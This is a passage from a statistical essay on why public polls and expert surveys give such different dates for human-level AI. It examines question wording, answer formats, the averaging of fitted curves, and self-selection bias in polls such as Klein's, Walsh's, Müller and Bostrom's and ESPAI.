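| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 47% |

Majorities rated each of the five statements likely. Since 61% rated the first likely and 63% the fourth, at least 24% of the sample must have rated both likely. It is hard to believe both statements, but they are not strictly incompatible, since a machine could escape control without being more intelligent than people.

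In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens how AI compared with the average person at thinking. A third thought AI was better, 29% thought it was worse and 25% thought the two were about the same. The four-point gap between "better" and "worse" is within the poll's margin of error. For the 58% who rated AI as at least equal to the average person, human-level AI in an everyday sense had already arrived, although those systems did not meet any of the main survey definitions.

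The answer depended heavily on whom AI was compared with. More people thought AI was the better thinker than thought it was the worse one, by 45 percentage points when the comparison was with a toddler, 27 points with a high school student and one point with a college professor. Of 14 named people, including respondents themselves, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more of the public rated above AI (27%) than below it (23%).

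Opinions also varied by type of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse, but on questions that need creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. People who used AI a lot rated it more highly on every type. In the 2014 and 2018 polls, more educated or technically trained respondents tended to be more doubtful, so direct experience of AI may push opinion in a different direction from formal education.

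Some of these comparisons provide little information about AI, because people were partly using the question to express what they thought of the politicians. In the same poll, 52% thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% thought it was better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans each rated AI above the other party.

On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked the company's American panel whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians cannot. The answer was already yes, since AI had by then solved several open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

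### The polls side by side

| Year | Poll | People | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Pew Research Center | 779 | Computers that converse like a human by 2050 | 81% definitely or probably |
| 2014 | Pew Research Center | 1,001 | Computers that make art as well as humans within 50 years | 51% yes, 45% no |
| 2018 | GovAI | 2,000 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median chance 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
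| 2023 | Sentience Institute | About 1,100 | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, with no definitions | Median 2, 5 and 5 years away |
| 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | 1,770 | AI will never surpass human intelligence | 61% likely |
| 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | 1,770 | AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% likely |
| 2026 | YouGov | 1,110 | Whether AI now thinks better than the average person | 33% better, 25% the same, 29% worse |

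### Early dates and "never"

The contradiction comes partly from the questions. A person can consistently believe that AI will soon match people at every intellectual task and that it will never surpass them. The questions also use different standards of comparison. GovAI's machine has to beat the median human, while the Yahoo statement refers to "human intelligence", which may make people think of Einstein or human creativity. The standard can matter a lot. In the July 2026 results, the public rated AI far above a high school student and about level with a professor.

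Wording probably can't explain all of the difference between the two polls. Three-quarters of GovAI's respondents gave at least a 70% chance that machines would be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2068. It would be strange if many of the same people thought that AI would never surpass human intelligence, although the polls were seven years apart and chatbots arrived in between.

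The answer options also matter. A respondent to the GovAI survey who thought HLMI impossible could express this only by giving a chance close to zero for each of three years. The Yahoo poll offered everyone "never" as an answer. YouGov also runs a twice-yearly series that takes a third approach. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) compiles its 11 waves between 7 January 2021 and 31 December 2025, each with 1,001 to 1,085 American adults. Respondents pick the statement they most agree with: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so, or that they never will. They can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". In this format, respondents can't agree with two opposite statements and don't have to name a date.

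Offering "never" as an answer can change a poll's median date even if no one changes their mind. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 35 expect human-level AI within five years, 25 expect it later and 40 think it will never come. If a pollster asks for a year and the 40 leave the question blank, the median answer falls within five years. If the pollster counts the 40 as later than any date, the median falls among the 25 who expect it later. A newspaper could accurately report from the same 100 people either that the public expects human-level AI within five years or that "never" is the most common answer.

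Another problem with the Yahoo poll is that "somewhat likely" covers a wide range of beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of ever surpassing people could consistently call both outcomes somewhat likely. For all five statements, "somewhat likely" was a more common answer than "very likely". Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and the statement about never surpassing humans begins with the uncontroversial claim that AI will continue to improve. The 61% is therefore better read as widespread uncertainty than as a settled belief that AI will never surpass humans.

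Many respondents had probably given the subject little thought. In October 2025, 42% of American adults had never used an AI chatbot, and only about 19% used one frequently or every day. People without a firm view still give an answer if the format calls for one. In 2010 only 1% told Pew's interviewers that they did not know whether computers would converse like humans, but respondents had to volunteer that answer because the interviewers did not offer it. The published results for the five Yahoo predictions have no "not sure" category, and likely and unlikely add up to 100%. In the same poll, a question about how AI would affect respondents' own lives did offer "not sure", and 17% chose it. In the GovAI survey, 18% chose "I don't know" when asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, but the forecasts count all 2,000 respondents.

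The public tends not to give bold answers to concrete questions about what AI will be able to do. In LEAP's forecasts of AI capabilities, the public matched the experts in only 9% of cases and expected slower progress in 71% of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. People who really expected AI to advance very quickly should have given bolder answers, so the early dates in the 2018 and 2023 polls are weak evidence that Americans foresaw rapid progress. Those dates may reflect what people took terms like AGI to mean more than how fast they expected AI to advance.

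## How wording and averaging change the date

Wording affects experts' answers too. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. The team assigned the two questions at random, so the 69-year gap comes from the questions, not from who answered them. The answer format and averaging method also change the date, but by less.

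### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's definition of full automation requires that, for any occupation, machines could "carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers". *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, says Katja Grace intended this wording to treat an occupation as just a complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI cannot arrive before full automation. But in all three surveys, respondents predicted HLMI decades before full automation.

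| Survey | HLMI, 10% | Full automation, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for full automation are also less stable. The 50% date moved later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years in little more than a year.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap but point to two differences between the questionnaires. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a catastrophe could have given a later date for full automation. The former employee doubts that this explains much. Nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than COVID is not likely enough in the next few decades to add sixty years, and most respondents probably did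 not read the two questions that closely.

The two groups also answered different questions just before giving their date. Those asked about full automation had first forecast when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and given a date for that too. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. So they had just been thinking about a job they considered especially hard to automate when they reached the main question. Those asked about HLMI had instead forecast when AI could do four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Respondents as a whole gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years.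 If people took the examples they saw as typical, "every task" would have seemed much easier than "every occupation".

The former employee's best guess is also that the gap comes from what people imagine a task to be. Some may have thought only of mental tasks, while occupations include physical work. But then they would have to believe that robots will need another half-century to match human hands, even with help from AI that outperforms every human researcher. Others may have thought of tasks as narrow and well specified. Much of a manager's or scientist's job is deciding what needs doing, and a machine could be excellent at assigned tasks without being able to do that.

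The phrase "automation of labour" may also have made respondents think of machines actually replacing workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility. If so, they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do the same jobs better and more cheaply. A commenter on the essay suggested that some researchers choose a distant date because full automation would include management and politics, and so would amount to AI taking over.

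The essay proposes asking the same people both questions, and checking in the published survey data whether respondents who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. Until then, it is unclear which date better represents what AI researchers believe about human-level AI. The essay rounds 2116 to "maybe never", so the choice is between human-level AI in a few decades and possibly never.

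Papers that report a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that date and the one for full automation, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts had also favored HLMI. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, announced that year's HLMI date and acknowledged that it was "biasedly not including" the other question.

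Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions, giving each equal weight. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event and the answers differ only because of the wording. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling the answers was an improvement.

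### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the ESPAI respondents gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) called "small", "even" and "high". The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI the last period was 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept for consistency. Each respondent used the same format throughout.

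In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two halves of the sample. Respondents who gave probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The median answers show the effect before any curve-fitting or averaging:

| Event | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
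|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Half the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, and the other half gave it 30%. The formats differ less for full automation. The only probability that appears in both columns is 10%, which falls at 40 years in one and 50 in the other.

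Question wording also has a large effect on forecasts for single occupations. Among people asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% gave a year later than 2043.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both formats in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, but asked about a different event. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults on when an AI system would be able to have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Among those who gave years, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Among those who gave probabilities, the median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%. After fitting a curve to each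 person's answers, the team found no significant difference between the formats, so the effect in ESPAI may not apply to every question or every group.

The two formats did conflict for distant dates, especially among the public. Members of the public who gave years put a 90% chance at a median of 2075, but those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at a median of only 60%. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who gave years could not choose "never", which may have made their dates too early. When asked directly for the chance that AI would never have such experiences, the public gave a median answer of 25%. Someone who gives that answer cannot consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, but the question required one.

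The GovAI survey of the public asked only for probabilities, the format that produced later dates among AI researchers. Unless this format has the opposite effect on the public, it cannot explain why the public's date for human-level AI was so much earlier than the researchers'.

### From three answers to one date

ESPAI's published date comes from the average of the respondents' fitted curves, so both the fitting and the averaging can move it.

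Suppose a respondent gives the median answers in the first row of the table: a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The form of this person's gamma curve depends on two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

t is the number of years after the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The software chooses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. For this respondent, a shape k of about 1.5 and a scale θ of about 17 years work well. The resulting curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

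A gamma curve has two parameters, so it cannot match every set of three answers, and some fits are poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers, and the pooled forecast hardly changed.

The dates for full automation depend more on the curves. Half the respondents gave no probability for any time beyond 50 years, and their median probability for 50 years was 10%. For most of that half, the year when full automation reaches a 50% chance comes from extending a curve far past their last answer.

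Averaging the curves can give a very different date from averaging people's dates. Suppose Ann thinks that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and Ben thinks it has a 50% chance within 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with k = 1:

- Ann: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)
- Ben: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/100)

| Years from now | Ann | Ben | Average |
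|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The average of Ann's and Ben's probabilities reaches 50% when 2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1, at about 26 years, whereas the mean of their median dates is 55 years. The average reaches 50% early because Ann's curve rises quickly, contributing 42 of the 50 percentage points by year 26. Both figures are correct, but someone who thought Ann and Ben equally likely to be right should give HLMI an even chance within about 26 years.

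A third person, Cal, is certain that HLMI will never happen. Cal's probability is 0% in every year, so Ann's and Ben's must add up to 150% before the average of the three reaches 50%. That takes about 100 years, compared with 26 years without Cal.

Averaging the years themselves would be much worse. With Cal's "never" entered as 100 million years, the mean of the three dates would be about 33 million years. In the real data, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000. If the coding of "never" accounts for nearly all of that mean, fewer than one respondent in a hundred answered "never".

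Averaging the curves brought the 50% date for HLMI forward by three to six years, far less than the 17-year difference between the averaged curves for the two question formats. Among people who gave years, the median answer was 20 years, and their averaged curve reaches 50% at 17 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the figures are 40 and 34 years.

The method matters more at the ends of the curve. Adamczewski's main alternative is to take the median probability in each year instead of the mean:

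| Forecast for 2023 | Averaging method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | Mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts above it. Pooling the two sets of answers with the mean could not give an earlier date than both, so the switch to the median must be responsible. Unlike the mean, the median is not affected by how extreme a minority's answers are.

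The mean also doesn't show the split over full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%. The two groups roughly balance at 2116, so that date is not what the typical researcher expects.

Neither method is clearly better. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This method works well if people mean exactly the probabilities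 they give, but it fails if even one answer is 0% or 100%, and ESPAI has many such answers.

Adamczewski recommends reporting a range instead of a single year, and how much respondents disagree. On the combined forecast, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### A share of the panel reported as a probability

A small change in wording can alter what a percentage means. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% for the "rapid" scenario as a probability.

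A formula shows how far the two can differ. Let p be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share they expect to choose it otherwise. The share they should expect on average is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This equals p if the whole panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would see it where there was none (a = 100%, b = 0%). With less agreement, the same 23% can reflect different beliefs. It implies a 16% chance of rapid progress if a is 90% and b is 10%, but a 33% chance if a is 60% and b is 5%. Someone might even answer 23% because they are sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

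The institute asked about the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote gives the organisers a definite result to score the forecasts against. But each answer then mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the other panellists. The "best match" wording also means that someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to count that outcome as "slow".

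According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the announcement and the report, but that doesn't fix the answers already given. If the institute confused a share with a probability, some respondents probably did too, and their answers don't show which ones. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids most of this problem, because a few dissenting panellists cannot change a majority verdict.

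### What can be compared

The safest comparison is between answers to the same question, in the same format, with the same averaging. ESPAI's HLMI dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come close to this. Grace and colleagues also tested the change from 2022 to 2023 using only people who gave years, and removed the most extreme answers before averaging. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12 years shorter in 2023, with a margin of error from 8 to 17 years. For full automation it was 38 years shorter, with a margin from 13 to 62. Opinion had clearly moved on both questions, but the size of the change is much less certain for full automation.

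AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the data from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is not directly comparable with the rest of this series, because the 2019 team reworded many questions as well as the definition of HLMI.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave a date of 2040, and ESPAI, which gave 2061, differed in question format as well as in definition and averaging. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years. Question format alone changed the date by 17 years in 2023, so it could account for part of the 21-year gap. The two dates don't show how much of the gap reflects a difference in opinion.

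Comparisons also go wrong when they mix years remaining with calendar dates. In 2022, Grace wrote that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, falling from 45 years to 37. The predicted date had moved only about two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059, because six years had passed in the meantime.

When definitions differ, the 10% dates are easier to compare than the 50% dates. In 2023, respondents' 10% dates for HLMI and full automation were 2027 and 2037, ten years apart, while their 50% dates were 69 years apart. Ten years is still a large gap, because the earlier date was only four years after the survey.

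## Who answers: self-selection in online polls and expert surveys

Surveys that ask the same question can give different dates because different people answer. In early 2017, Toby Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's question and definition of high-level machine intelligence in his survey for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median date of 2040, but Walsh's AI researchers gave 2061, even though AI had advanced quickly in the four years between the surveys.

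When surveyors pick people at random, a person's opinion doesn't affect whether they are asked. Anyone can choose to answer an open online poll, so the result is biased if people's opinions affect that choice, for example if those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to click on a poll about it. Random samples can have the same problem, because the people picked can refuse to answer.

### Klein's 888 answers

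In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein, then with the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal online poll asking, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" It drew 888 answers, and about half gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified nature. Klein had no list of invited people, so no response rate can be calculated, and it is unclear what larger group the 888 might represent.

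In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) still used Klein's poll as evidence, along with the AI@50 vote and their own survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. They concluded from all three that many informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, and that this was no longer a fringe belief. Klein's poll and the AGI survey do agree, but 82% of voters at AI@50 had chosen "more than 50 years" or "never". Most of those voters did not work on AGI, while all 21 people in the AGI survey had already thought about it a good deal.

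Klein's poll also supplies most of the predictions in the largest collection. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathered public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts (2015) expanded the list to 1,300, of which 888 (68%) come from Klein's poll. Another 65 are individual statements, and about 350 come from all the other surveys combined.

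The median of the whole database mostly reflects what Klein's friends thought. It is about the 650th prediction in order of date. If all 412 other predictions were earlier than every one of Klein's, the median would be the 238th of Klein's answers. If they were all later, it would be the 650th. So the median always falls in roughly the middle half of Klein's answers, whatever everyone else predicted.

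AI Impacts reported each survey's median separately. All six surveys in the database that asked for a 50% date had medians between 2040 and 2050, and the median of the individual statements was 2042. Those statements are self-selected too, and Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, noted that early dates are more likely to be published than late ones.

### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much self-selection distorts an average. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population is:

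error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, a measure of how much people differ. The correlation across the whole population between answering the poll and holding the opinion is ρ.

The formula comes from giving everyone in the population two numbers. R is 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else. G is 1 for people who expect human-level AI before 2050 and 0 for everyone else. The sample's average of G equals the population's average of R × G divided by its average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population's average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term. The formula is exact, but it assumes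 that people report their opinions truthfully.

Suppose that 250 million adults could have answered a poll like Klein's and 888 did. Half of them said "before 2050", but the true share among all adults was 35%. Then:

- f = 888 / 250,000,000 ≈ 0.0000036, so √((1 − f) / f) ≈ 531
- σ = √(0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.477
- error = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15
- ρ = 0.15 / (531 × 0.477) ≈ 0.0006

A correlation of 0.0006 between expecting human-level AI before 2050 and answering the poll is enough to put the result 15 points off. It means that about five in every million people who expected it answered, compared with just under three in every million of the rest. The poll's 888 answers were therefore about as accurate as a random sample of ten people, which would typically miss by 0.477 / √10, or about 15 points.

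A correlation this small can still reflect strong self-selection, because ρ cannot be large when so few people answer. Even if all 888 volunteers had said "before 2050", it would have been only about 0.0026. In the example, people with early dates were nearly twice as likely to answer as everyone else.

Collecting more answers does not reduce the error if the lean stays the same, a problem Meng sums up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A pollster who treated the 888 answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 3 points. With 14,866 answers, the reported margin would shrink to 0.8 points, but the result would still be 15 points off and only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

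The statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a poll of 99% of the population would come close to the truth because it covers nearly everyone, but a poll that is merely huge gets very little of this protection. On Meng's figures, if the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer is 0.05, a poll of half of all American voters would be worth no more than 400 random respondents.

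Pollsters can't calculate ρ from the answers alone, because everyone in the sample answered. They can calculate it only when they learn the truth some other way, as they do after an election. From a large 2016 survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting intention and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random answers. Opinion polls about AI have no election result to check against, so the nearest substitute would be to put the same question to a random sample.

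### Readers of an article and of a book

Walsh recruited 548 non-experts through an article in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers. The article was about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. It also discussed a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. It ended by inviting readers to take the survey and help find the "wisdom of the crowd".

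These respondents had chosen to read about an AI victory, finished the article and then clicked. They had also just read about machines beating people and taking their jobs, which could have changed their answers even if the readers had been a random sample. The website's audience was not typical either. It was 36% Australian and 29% American, 85% had at least an undergraduate degree, and 40% reported an income above $100,000.

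Everyone first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades, and then gave dates for HLMI.

| Group | Occupations at risk, mean | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI experts | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 548 non-experts | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

(Only 473 of the non-experts are in the occupation figures. The latest date on offer was "after 2100", so 2109 and 2118 must be extrapolations.)

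Walsh inferred that the public's expectations might need dampening, but his non-expert respondents were readers who followed a link, not a representative sample of the public. The conclusion that non-experts give earlier dates than researchers still holds, since GovAI's nationally representative sample gave an even earlier date, 2026. The 22-year gap between Walsh's two groups is less reliable, because a different article on a different website could have produced a different number.

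The wisdom of crowds depends on individual errors cancelling out, but shared errors do not cancel, and people drawn by an article about AI probably share some.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, ran a poll to accompany Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 answers, about 17 times as many as Klein's poll received. The questions included when AI might outperform people at all intellectual tasks, whether respondents wanted superintelligence and who should control it. The survey met Tegmark's stated aim of including as many voices as possible, but as a measure of public opinion it has the same weakness as Klein's poll.

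Open polls also have trouble stopping people from answering more than once. Personal links largely kept uninvited people out of Müller and Bostrom's expert survey, but the public version had no such protection. In *Questionnaire*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) could only ask visitors to fill it in "but only once".

### AGI conferences and other researchers

Expert surveys usually start from a list of names, and the choice of list can matter as much as who on it answers. Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups shows both effects.

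| Group | How the surveyors reached them | Response rate | 50% date | 90% date | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, Oxford | Announced at the meeting, emailed about ten days later | 65% | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | Emailed a year after the meeting | 49% | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | Emailed without prior contact | 29% | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
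| Greek AI association | Mailing list | 10% | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |

The AGI participants were 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered. They worked on the survey's subject and knew the surveyors, who had organised or hosted their conferences. When asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of them picked whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software), compared with none of the most cited authors.

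Walsh suspected that the AGI participants had made the overall date in Müller and Bostrom's survey earlier, so he surveyed authors from two general AI conferences. His median of 2061 supports the suspicion, but the AGI participants cannot explain the whole 21-year difference, because Müller and Bostrom's other three groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050. Walsh's answer options were also coarser, jumping from 2050 to 2075, so his median is known only to fall between those years, and he estimated 2061 by interpolation.

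Walsh describes a similar check that Oren Etzioni had made in 2016. Etzioni wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 of them (41%) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. Asked when superintelligence would arrive, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts were not worried. But "more than 25 years" covers everything after 2041. That includes the date that the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave for HLMI, a less capable machine than superintelligence, so the two surveys barely conflict.

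Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of a 2011 conference suggests that attending an event can matter more to people's answers than their profession. They found no real differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics. In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg called the participants a self-selected group whose answers proved nothing in particular. He noted that the results fitted those of Klein and the 2009 AGI survey, and suggested that people who answer such surveys tend to have similar mental models.

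Agreement between the early surveys is weak evidence, because three polls of people with the same interests can easily produce similar results, and some people took part in more than one.

### Who declines, and what surveyors can check

Response rates matter because, in Meng's formula, the error from self-selection grows as the share of people who answer falls. If an opinion divides a profession evenly and holding it has a correlation of 0.1 with answering, the survey would be about 4 points off if 65% of the profession answered, 12 points off at 15% and 15 points off at 10%. But a high response rate reduces this error only for the people invited. Even if every participant at the AGI conferences had answered, the survey would have measured only the opinion of people who attend AGI conferences.

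Müller and Bostrom feared that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would not bother to reply, so their invitation asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, declined, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Some who did reply also had doubts. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Mark Bishop suspected an "over-optimistic bias" in the choice of people, and Tom Ziemke thought that most of the questions made sense only to those who believed HLMI was possible.

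To check for bias from non-response, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by email. Three answered. The two cited authors gave dates earlier than their group's median, and the philosophy participant gave a date later than the philosophy group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. People as firmly opposed as Dreyfus were probably among the least likely to reply, even when pressed.

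The 2023 ESPAI survey was far larger, with 2,778 responses. Grace and colleagues note that its 15% response rate was normal for a big survey. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and rates of around 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. A normal response rate can still produce a biased result. If answering had a correlation of just 0.05 with expecting HLMI by 2047, the survey would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 70, and its result could be up to 6 percentage points off. ESPAI's averaged forecast rises quickly until 2047 and slowly after that, so if it was 6 points too high, researchers' true 50% date would be 3 to 13 years later.

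Nobody knows the real correlation, but the team tried to keep it small by paying respondents and sending at least four reminders. It also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people could not easily decide whether to respond based on their views. This only partly hid the topic, because the emails named some of the researchers and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, which had received plenty of publicity.

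The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of researchers working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps affect the date only if the groups disagree about it, and most did not differ significantly. The exception was respondents who took their first degree in Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. If 84% is the right correction for them, their true share was about 46%. Adding the missing 7 points would bring the overall date forward by a little under a year (0.07 × 11), so selection by region was a minor problem.

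Selection by interest is harder to rule out. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,113 respondents, about 40% of the sample, had thought either "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of these, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about the impacts. If interested researchers were also more likely to respond, the answers about danger are skewed. Grace and colleagues find it reassuring that only 10.3% of respondents had given the social impacts "a great deal" of thought, and only 7.6% had given that much to when HLMI would arrive, but these figures leave out everyone who answered "a lot". The team could compare respondents' citations and employers with those of non-respondents, but not how much each group had thought about AI.

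Another reassuring sign is that few respondents saw themselves as outliers. When the team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot".

### Choosing the field

A defender of online polls can reply that experts are self-selected too, because they chose their careers. Sam Freed of the University of Sussex, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, said that only strong optimism about the foreseeable future kept him in the field of human-like AI. Paying respondents and sending reminders cannot correct for this kind of self-selection.

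The choice to become an AI researcher could bias a survey's forecast of HLMI as much as the choice to click a link biases an online poll. This doesn't matter if the survey is only meant to find out what AI researchers believe.

The size of the bias is uncertain. If optimism drew people into AI, researchers should give earlier dates for human-level AI than outsiders, and in 2015 Grace thought they did. But the outsiders in that database were mostly people with a reason to make a public prediction. Walsh's readers and GovAI's representative sample gave earlier dates than researchers, so either career optimism is weak among ordinary AI researchers or what they learn on the job outweighs it. Walsh's robotics experts, who had chosen a different field, gave almost the same date as the AI experts, which also suggests the effect is small.

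Career choice can also bias forecasts towards later dates. Most AI researchers work on specialised problems, and some may have chosen them because they thought general intelligence was out of reach. Selection would then affect their late forecasts as much as it affects the early forecasts of AGI researchers.

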